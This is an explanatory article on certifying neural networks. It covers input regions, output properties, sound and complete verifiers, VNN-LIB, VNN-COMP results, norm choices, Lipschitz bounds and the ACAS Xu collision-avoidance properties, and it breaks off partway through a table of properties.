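# Specifications for certifying neural networks: input regions, output properties and kinds of guarantee

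## What a certification problem states

A neural network is a function whose parameters a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so engineers cannot tell from its code how it will behave on other inputs. They need another reason to trust a network before putting it in an aircraft or a power grid. Certifying a network means proving, or establishing with a stated level of confidence, that its outputs have a given property for a given set of inputs. The field is also called neural network verification, and a program that certifies networks is called a verifier.

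Every such result is relative to a specification: an input region and an output property, with a statement of how often the property must hold. In the basic case it must hold always. Write f for the network, X for the input region and P for the output property. The problem is then to show that

P(f(x)) holds for all x in X,

or else to find a counterexample, meaning an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false.

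Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give a small example from adaptive cruise control. The network takes a car's speed, the relative speed of another car and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration. The input region is a box with speed from 0 to 50, relative speed from −50 to 50 and distance from 0 to 150. The output property is that the acceleration lies between −3 and 1. A proof covers every combination of values in the box, but not a car travelling at 51. It also does not show that the acceleration is sensible, since a network that always returned −3 would satisfy the specification.

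### Why tests do not settle the question

Testing a network on one input shows only whether the property holds for that input. The cruise-control box contains far more inputs than anyone could test, so testing can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

Neural networks often behave differently on neighbouring inputs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace the field's interest in robustness to a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that imperceptible changes to an image could flip an accurate classifier's answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A correct answer on one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the network will classify near-copies correctly.

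In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that could prove properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. They ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, among other properties, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, later repaired gaps in the proof and extended the hardness result to networks with a single layer.

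### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the property holds throughout the region. "Violated" comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means the verifier could not decide, which gives no information about the network.

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A method can easily be sound without being complete, as a network small enough to work by hand shows.

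The network has two inputs and two classes, with scores

s₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and s₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.5) the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network predicts class 1. The specification is local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within a distance ε of the given one. This set of inputs is called a norm ball. Here ε = 0.3, and distance is measured by the L-infinity norm, one of several possible choices, which is the largest change to any coordinate. Then x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂, independently, from 0.2 to 0.8. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the output property as the requirement that the margin, the predicted class's score minus the highest other score, stay above zero. In this example the margin is s₁ − s₂, which equals 1 at the centre of the ball.

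The sum x₁ + x₂ is always at least 0.9, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged and s₁ = x₁ + x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second score is x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂, which has a minimum of 0.4 at x₂ = 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, the second score is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.4, and the property holds.

Case-by-case reasoning of this sort gets expensive with thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers start with something cheaper. The cheapest is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound for each quantity through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the rule for a linear layer: to get a lower bound on an output, use the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with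 a negative weight, and do the reverse for an upper bound. In the example:

- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.9, 2.1], and so does s₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 1.1], so s₂ lies in [0, 1.1].
- The margin is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

For radius ε, the interval bound is 1 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε for any ε up to 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore proves robustness only for radii below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5.

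No input in the ball has a margin of −0.2. The first score falls to 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.7, and the second rises to 1.1 only when x₁ = 1.3. Computing a separate interval for each score loses the fact that both depend on the same x₁. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show this with the same weights. When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the sum of the layer's two outputs, before any ReLU, lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. The interval method is sound because the computed range always contains the true one. It is incomplete because at ε = 0.3 it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample and must return "unknown".

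When a bound is inconclusive, splitting the input region can help. Splitting the ball at x₁ = 1 and running interval arithmetic on each half gives s₁ ≥ 0.9 and s₂ ≤ 0.8 on the left, and s₁ ≥ 1.2 and s₂ ≤ 1.1 on the right. The margin is at least 0.1 in both halves, which proves the property. Most of the leading verifiers use this scheme, called branch and bound: they compute a quick bound, split wherever it is inconclusive, and repeat. Many tools split on a ReLU instead of an input, and treat the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, only a linear program remains, a fact Sälzer and Lange use in their proof. Computers can solve linear programs exactly in polynomial time, so the procedure is complete. But n ReLUs can mean up to 2ⁿ cases, and verifiers run under time limits, so in practice a complete verifier can also return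 "unknown".

If the radius is raised to 0.51, the second input can reach −0.01, and at (1, −0.01) the scores are 0.99 and 1.01. This point is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once, without trusting the verifier. Random testing might well have missed the counterexamples, because they fill only the strip where x₂ is negative, about 1% of the ball. A hundred uniformly random tests would all pass 37% of the time.

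### Writing a specification for a machine

A verifier takes the network and the specification as files. The network is usually in ONNX, an open format for trained models. The specification is in VNN-LIB, a language that Demarchi and colleagues based on SMT-LIB, the established input language for logic solvers.

A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample. It states the input region as it is and then the opposite of the output property, so "class 1 scores higher than class 2" turns into "class 2 scores at least as high as class 1". For the network above, in the current version of the language and leaving out the line with the version number:

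```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.3))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.8))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Counting starts at zero, so Y[0] is the score of class 1. The verifier looks for an input that makes every assertion true. It returns "unsat" if none exists, which proves the property, and "sat" if the property is violated. With ten classes, the last line becomes an "or" over nine comparisons, since a counterexample needs only one other class to score at least as high. Users have to negate the property by hand, which is easy to get backwards, and Cordeiro and colleagues count this among the language's defects. They also criticize its length, estimating that one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs.

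*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper problems with version 1.0. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and tools came to accept incompatible dialects. It assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not express properties that compare two runs, such as that raising an input never lowers the output, or that a compressed copy of a network agrees with the original. Users got round this by merging networks into one file before verification, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Users also could not specify whether the solver should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. Finally, the language had no formal semantics to define the mathematical question each file represents, so nobody could prove a solver correct against it.

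*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in 2026. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and gives every input and output a number type. The type "real" in the example lets a solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, with the known risk that the result does not hold for the deployed program, which uses rounded arithmetic. A query still describes the counterexample, but it can now declare several networks and constrain values in hidden layers. It can also mark one network as identical to another, or as having the same structure with different weights. Because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to an abstract interface that each ONNX version has to fill in. They checked the whole definition in Agda, a program for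 machine-checked proofs.

### The competition, and a score for networks

Since 2020 researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An instance is one network, one specification and one timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as a hundred images for the same classifier. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

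At those rates, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. But the organisers rarely know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. A false "proved" therefore goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks help catch some of these errors. One encodes logic formulas whose answers its author knows beforehand, and the other contains planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, reports "proved" when sampling and optimisation find no violation, though such results are unsound according to its own description.

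The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. An intentionally plain entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and otherwise computes bounds without any splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Finding violations is, on this evidence, the easier half of the job. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting does not explain the whole gap.)

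The contest ranks verifiers, while researchers rank networks by verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies as locally robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Timeouts |
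|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network's verified robust accuracy is almost six points lower, but the network may not be less robust. An image counts as uncertified if the verifier times out, even if no counterexample exists, so verified robust accuracy is only a lower bound on the share of images where the network is correct and robust. If every timed-out image were robust, the true shares would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one, making the wider network more robust. The measure depends on both the network and the verifier, so a low value can result from either.

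### Where probability can enter

A deterministic guarantee, the kind discussed so far, proves that the property holds for every input in the region. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the probability that the property fails. The randomness can come from the inputs, the model or the certifier, and what the guarantee means depends on which.

A probabilistic specification adds a probability distribution over X and allows P(f(x)) to fail with probability at most δ when x is drawn from it. The natural choice is the distribution of inputs the network receives in operation, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this usually has no precise mathematical description. In the ball of radius 0.51 above, the property fails with probability just under 1% when inputs are drawn uniformly, so the network meets the probabilistic specification with δ = 0.01 even though the property doesn't hold for every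 input.

A random model, such as a language model that samples its words or an image generator that starts from noise, can give different outputs on the same input. The guarantee can still cover every x in X, with the probability taken only over the model's own randomness. Sometimes a specification can avoid probability by treating the noise as another input. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this with an image generator that takes a distance and four noise values. It restricts all five to small ranges and requires the property to hold for every combination.

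A certifier that relies on random samples can issue a wrong certificate because of an unlucky draw, even when the network and the property are both fixed. The probability that a certificate computed this way is correct is its confidence level. Two tools in the 2026 contest, NNV and n2v, include a sampling mode, and NNV's scales better to large networks and inputs than its exact methods do. The confidence level describes the reliability of the sampling procedure, not the network's failure rate δ. Suppose someone draws 299 random points from a ball and, if all of them pass, certifies that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were really 1% or more, all 299 would pass with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, a little under 5%, so the procedure has a confidence level of 95%.

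### Two meanings of "stability"

Output stability means that a small change in the input changes a numerical output by at most a stated amount. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness this way, requiring that inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ. Local robustness, by contrast, concerns only the predicted class. In the worked example at radius 0.3, each score can move by as much as 0.6 from its starting value, but the class never changes. A network that returns a number, such as the cruise controller, has no class to preserve, so output stability is the closest counterpart to local robustness.

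Lyapunov stability, a concept from control theory, means that a controlled system that starts near its target state stays near it. The certificates discussed here also show that the system converges to that state. This differs from output stability, since a controller that always returned the same command would have perfectly stable output, but a drone using it could still crash. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves, so a system that starts with V below some level c stays below that level. A VNN-COMP benchmark turns this into a certification problem for a small quadrotor model. Each of its 80 instances covers a random ring of states, those with V between two values. The benchmark models the flight dynamics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the physics, so a proof applies to a physical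 quadrotor only as far as that approximation holds.

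## The case for certifying every small change in a norm ball

Most published results for certified image classifiers use one specification, local robustness in a norm ball around each test image. Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend this choice in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), where ℓp refers to L2, L-infinity and related norms. They concede that its practical impact was unclear after a decade of research, since few practitioners used certified defences and many deployed vulnerable models anyway.

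Proponents mainly argue that local robustness is a minimal requirement wherever security matters. People usually cannot see a tiny change to an image, so a classifier that changes its answer because of one must be relying on features that a person would reject as irrelevant, however accurate it is on ordinary images. A network that fails this test has a real defect, though passing is not enough to make it safe.

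They also value the norm ball because it is exact. The distance between two images can be computed in one line, but there is no formula for whether they look the same to a person. An engineer could train a second network to judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a certificate that relied on the second network would be unsound.

Finally, the methods carry over to other regions. For example, a single angle describes a rotation of an image, so limiting that angle gives a norm ball in the space of angles, even though the rotated images do not form one in pixel space.

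The minimality argument works only if ε is small enough that the true class cannot change inside the ball. Whether this holds depends on the norm and the radius.

### Local robustness as a margin

Write s_j(x) for the score of class j, and y for the class predicted at the original input x₀. Local robustness with radius ε requires the margin

m(x) = s_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of s_j(x),

to stay above zero for every x within ε of x₀.

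Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use the same formula in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, but take y to be the correct class. If y is the predicted class instead, a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong at x₀ can be certified to stay wrong throughout the ball around x₀. Verified robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified images.

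Brau and colleagues also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may resist every attack even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but it may not be robust, since that distance may be tiny.

### What each norm allows an attacker to change

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1, so one step of 8-bit colour is 1/255. The norms differ in how they combine changes to these numbers.

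| Norm | Size of a change | What a radius of ε allows |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change to any value | changing all 3,072 values by ε each |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | changing one value by ε, or all of them by ε/55.4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | changing one value by ε, or all of them by ε/3,072 |
| L0 | number of values changed | replacing ε values with anything at all |

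An L-infinity ball suits faint noise spread over the whole image. L2 and L1 balls also allow concentrated changes, such as a few conspicuous pixels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 83.8% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7% at 3.0. It uses randomized smoothing, a sampling method whose guarantees are probabilistic. An L1 change of 3.0 can turn one pixel from black to white or, if spread evenly over the image, change each value by only a quarter of a colour step.

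L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double its L0 size. It is also awkward to verify, because the attacker chooses which values to change, and there are about 2.3 quadrillion ways to pick five values out of 3,072. A VNN-COMP benchmark for a large ImageNet classifier avoids this problem by choosing the pixels at random in advance. Ladner and colleagues describe its specifications as ranging from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values. Once the pixels are fixed, the region is an ordinary box, and a proof does not cover an attacker who picks a different pixel.

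Boxes are what bound-propagating verifiers handle best. In any of the first three norms, it is easy to bound a single weighted sum of the inputs. The most that a change of size ε can add to a sum with weights w is

- ε · (sum of the |wᵢ|) for L-infinity,
- ε · (square root of the sum of the wᵢ²) for L2,
- ε · (largest |wᵢ|) for L1.

Interval arithmetic encloses the output of every layer in another box, so the same rules work throughout the network. But an L2 ball turns into an ellipsoid after one linear layer and into something more complicated after a ReLU. A verifier can enclose the ball in a box at the start. For a ball of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, however, the smallest such box has corners 27.7 from the centre, and most networks fail somewhere in a region that large.

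Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that no verifier applied after training had achieved nontrivial L2 results on adversarially trained networks of the size used in VNN-COMP. Most existing L2 results come from smoothing or from networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change.

### Lipschitz bounds

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the vector of scores by more than L·r, with both distances in the same norm. Brau and colleagues give the certificate that follows. The predicted class cannot change within a radius of

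m(x) / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm's number. The power of 2 is there because the margin is a difference of two scores. In L-infinity, the top score can fall by L·r while its rival rises by L·r, so the margin can shrink by 2L·r. In L2 the two scores share a total movement of L·r. The worst split is even, and the margin shrinks by at most √2 · L·r. In L1 the factor is 1.

The two-input network from earlier, with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how much the choice of norm affects the certified radius. Its margin at (1, 0.5) is 1. In the L2 norm, the linear layer stretches every vector by √2 and ReLU never increases distances, so L = √2 and the certified radius is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. This equals the exact L2 distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary, (1, 0). In the L-infinity norm, L = 2 and the certified radius is 1/(2 · 2) = 0.25, which matches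 the interval arithmetic result and is half the true radius.

Unlike a local proof, such a bound holds at every input, including untested ones, and gives a radius for each input from a single run of the network on that input.

Finding a good L for an ordinary trained network is hard. The fast method multiplies the layers' constants, which compounds any overestimates. If the constant for each of 20 layers is 20% too large, the bound is 38 times too large and the certified radius 38 times too small. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, typically by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal so that they don't stretch vectors. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this: penalise deviations from orthogonality during training, compute each matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal one, or restrict the optimiser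 to orthogonal matrices. Penalties only bring the matrices close to orthogonal, so a bound of 1 is no longer guaranteed.

Besides controlling L, training has to reward large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has certificates that are correct but too small to be useful. Mangal and colleagues argue that, with a loss that does this, certification need not reduce accuracy in principle. They cite Klas Leino's result that if inputs of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate equal to the exact distance to its decision boundary. But the theorem does not show that training will find this function, and approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone requires.

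Standard attention, the central mechanism in language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its rate of change has no upper bound. Researchers have built modified versions with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Converting a certificate from one norm to another

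For any change δ to an input with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality holds because the largest squared change is one term in the sum. The right one holds because no squared change exceeds the largest, so the sum is at most d times the largest square, and its square root is at most √d times the size of the largest change. Neither inequality can be improved in general, since the left is an equality when only one change is nonzero and the right is an equality when all the changes have the same size.

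An L2 certificate of radius r covers the L-infinity ball of radius r/√d. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity radius of about 0.009, or 2.3/255. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains changes of L2 length up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, but a certificate for that ball guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because the whole change could be to one input value.

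Neither kind of certificate makes the other redundant. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers a change to one colour value of almost half its range, which is outside the 8/255 box. The box, in turn, includes a faint pattern over the whole image with an L2 norm more than three times the radius of the L2 ball.

Conversion is still sometimes the best available method. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), researchers obtained state-of-the-art L-infinity results by converting L2 guarantees from smoothing. In the two-input network, for example, the L2 radius of 0.5 converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35, which is larger than the 0.25 from interval arithmetic but smaller than the true limit of 0.5.

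### Confidence, abstention and numerical outputs

Local robustness makes no distinction between a near-tie and a confident mistake. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, bring in the network's confidence, as measured by the softmax function: the confidence in class t is e^(s_t) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all classes. They cover several properties:

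- Relaxed robustness: every input in the ball either keeps its class or gets a confidence below a threshold τ.
- Strong robustness: the confidence in the original class never falls below a set level.
- Top-k robustness: the k highest-scoring classes remain the same set.

One of their CIFAR-10 networks classifies a picture as a horse with 85.6% confidence. It classifies an altered version within an L-infinity radius of 16/255 as a deer, but with only 24.1% confidence. The network is therefore not locally robust at this picture, but it passes the relaxed test at τ = 80% because all the counterexamples have low confidence. The network is also 96.2% confident that another picture shows a ship, and a small change lowers this to 22.2% without changing the class. This drop violates strong robustness but not local robustness.

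The two properties also give different results for the small network. At radius 0.3, its predicted class never changes, but its confidence can fall from 73% to just under 60%, so it would fail a strong test that requires at least 60% confidence. At radius 0.51, it has counterexamples, but none has a confidence above 50.5%, so it passes a relaxed test with a threshold of 80%.

Verifiers mostly handle linear conditions, but softmax uses exponentials. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace each confidence condition with one on score differences. For τ = 80%, the new condition requires the top class to lead the runner-up by less than ln 4, about 1.39. This always implies a confidence below 80%, so a proof is sound. But with ten classes, confidence can be as low as 31% when the lead is 1.39, so the check can reject networks that satisfy the original property. They then append a few layers that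 reduce the condition to the sign of one output, so existing verifiers can handle it without modification. They tested this method on 8,870 problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters, and it outperformed earlier encodings by a significant margin.

Relaxed robustness is useful only if something happens when confidence is low, such as sending the image to a person. It also relies on softmax scores as a measure of confidence, and these can be a poor guide to how often the network is right.

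Abstention addresses another limitation of local certificates, which cover only the neighbourhoods of known test images. A deployed network receives new inputs, which someone may already have altered. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that runs the certifier on every incoming input, returns the class if the input is certifiably robust, and otherwise declines to answer. If the system accepts x, the network gives one class throughout the ball of radius ε around x. Any two accepted inputs within ε of each other therefore get the same class, a property called global robustness. If an attacker made an accepted input by altering an original by at most ε, the network gives both the same class.

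Without abstention, no classifier that uses more than one class could meet this condition. On any path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog, the answer switches somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. Abstaining creates a gap between the classes, but an attacker can push inputs into that gap and make the system useless, even without causing wrong answers. With abstention, verified robust accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the system answers correctly.

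A certifier that runs on every input also has to be fast. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 results in which leading verifiers took up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small network. With a known Lipschitz constant L, the system only has to check that the margin exceeds a fixed number, which is √2 · L·ε for the L2 norm.

For networks that return a number, the counterpart is output stability:

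|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every x within ε of x₀.

A bound δ on the change in output limits the size of an error, which no certificate about classes does. A Lipschitz bound gives δ = L·ε for all inputs, and a verifier can often prove a smaller δ around one input. The aerospace company Collins supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Their robustness specifications let between 2 and 16 of the readings vary by 5% to 40%. The acceptable δ depends on the use. An error that only shifts a maintenance appointment could mislead a pilot who sees the same estimate in flight. Mangal and colleagues give this dependence as a reason for concentrating on classifiers, where a change of class means the same thing everywhere.

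Output stability of the scores proves local robustness only when the margin exceeds 2δ. In the small network at radius 0.3, the margin does not exceed 2δ.

### How researchers choose ε

In principle, ε should be as large as possible without allowing the true class to change. The data limit how large that can be, because if two images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap and no classifier can be correct and locally robust at both. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that classes in the standard image datasets are far enough apart to avoid this at the usual radii. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 would be far too large, since an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. These limits rule out large values of ε but don't determine which smaller value to use.

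In practice researchers take their radii from earlier papers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet "to align with recent literature". For L2, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use 36/255 on ImageNet to match work on Lipschitz networks, and 1 to match work on smoothing. Sharing radii usefully makes results comparable, but it is not evidence that 8/255 marks any boundary in human vision or in what attackers can do.

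The usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10, 36/255, is small. The largest L-infinity ball that fits inside this L2 ball has radius 0.65/255, less than one colour step. An attacker who changes values by one step each can alter 1,296 of the 3,072 values in an image without leaving the L2 ball. The L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains changes whose L2 length is up to about twelve times the L2 radius.

Benchmark designers also want problems of the right difficulty. The VNN-COMP benchmark for vision transformers fixes ε at 1/255 and drops every image for which an attack succeeds or a simple verifier finds a proof. A benchmark on power grids sets both the size of the change and the permitted error by checking whether a standard attack easily finds a counterexample. One on traffic signs tries ε values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These are sensible ways to compare verifiers, but the share of instances that a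 tool proves on such a benchmark doesn't estimate how robust the networks are.

A single ε also makes sense only if all inputs share a scale, which is reasonable to assume for pixels. The cruise controller's inputs include speeds and distances, so the same ε would mean something different for each input, and the engineer has to set a range for each one.

### Current certified accuracies

Ladner and colleagues report results at 2/255 for two CIFAR-10 networks, which belong to a set of six that supplies a VNN-COMP benchmark. All six were trained with MTL-IBP, a method whose loss combines an upper bound on the worst case in the ball, computed with interval arithmetic, and a lower bound from a simulated attack. With the same time limit for all six, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks (10,000 per network).

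The table lists the standard-width networks from that benchmark, followed by the best L2 results of Hu and colleagues. To make the norms comparable, one column shows the most that every value can change at once while the certificate still applies. The ImageNet conversions assume the usual 150,528 values per image.

| Dataset | Certified ball | Change to every value covered | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy |
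|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 0.09/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 0.66/255 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

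At 8/255 the verifier timed out on only 1.34% of images, so a better verifier could raise verified robust accuracy from 35.49% to at most 36.83%. Nearly all the shortfall comes from the network itself. Widening the network does not improve verified robust accuracy either. The wider network reaches 34.60%, with a standard accuracy of 57.74%.

Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at this radius has stalled. They searched systematically for good training settings and compared methods across the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and verified robust accuracy. At 8/255, plain interval training from 2019 still offers some of the best trade-offs among methods of its family. But 35.49% is not the best known result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves 8/255 out of its comparison of ReLU networks because Lipschitz-based methods have been the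 "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

Published figures in this area also tend to be too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them using separate validation images, every method's trade-offs on CIFAR-10 got worse.

The L2 results come from LipNeXt, a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. Its layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, shift parts of the image by one position, and take absolute values of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions, because Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table depend on extra training images from a generative model. Without them, the best accuracy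 is 85.0%, with 73.2% verified robust accuracy at 36/255.

Two rows of the table are roughly comparable, because the L2 certificate of 108/255 covers almost the same uniform change as the L-infinity certificate of 2/255. LipNeXt has the L2 certificate on 55.8% of images, while the network trained directly for the L-infinity box has the L-infinity certificate on 66.04%. LipNeXt is more accurate on unaltered images, and its certificate also covers concentrated changes that the box excludes. However, it is a far larger network, with 512 million parameters.

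The two ImageNet rows describe separately trained networks, since Hu and colleagues tuned each for its own radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is 8 points above the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. At radius 36/255, it leads by only half a point, over a network that benefited from generated training images.

Network size seems to be part of the explanation, as Leino's result would suggest. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its verified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This counts against a fixed trade-off between the two measures. But on CIFAR-10 without extra images, doubling the width raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% while verified robust accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on a small dataset, and the larger networks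 improved on both measures when generated images were added.

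## The case for certifying what the task requires: safety, monotonicity and control stability

Engineers who work on aircraft, control systems and computer infrastructure usually start from what the network has to do. They want proof that it meets a requirement over the whole range of conditions it will operate in, which local robustness around a few samples does not provide. Cordeiro and colleagues call such requirements domain-specific properties and point out that the field began with them, since researchers were verifying neural controllers before they turned to the robustness of image classifiers.

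This is practical because a controller's inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so a few inequalities can describe every input the system will meet. Norm balls cover such ranges poorly. If a network has five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 fills at most 0.1⁵ of the input space, so covering the space would take at least 100,000 balls. Many of the local robustness proofs would also fail, because the property cannot hold near the points where a collision-avoidance system rightly switches from "turn left" to "turn right".

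### The ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified collision-avoidance networks from an early version of a system called ACAS Xu. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. The neural networks that replace the table take less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not consider this enough.

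Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five of them are inputs to the network: the distance to the intruder, the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The other two determine which network to use: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers rounded to nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. That gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each returns a score for "clear of conflict", for weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and for strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest of these five scores.

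Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Four of them, with angles in radians, are:

| Property | Input region | Output property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft; own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s; intruder's speed ≤ 60 ft/s | score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
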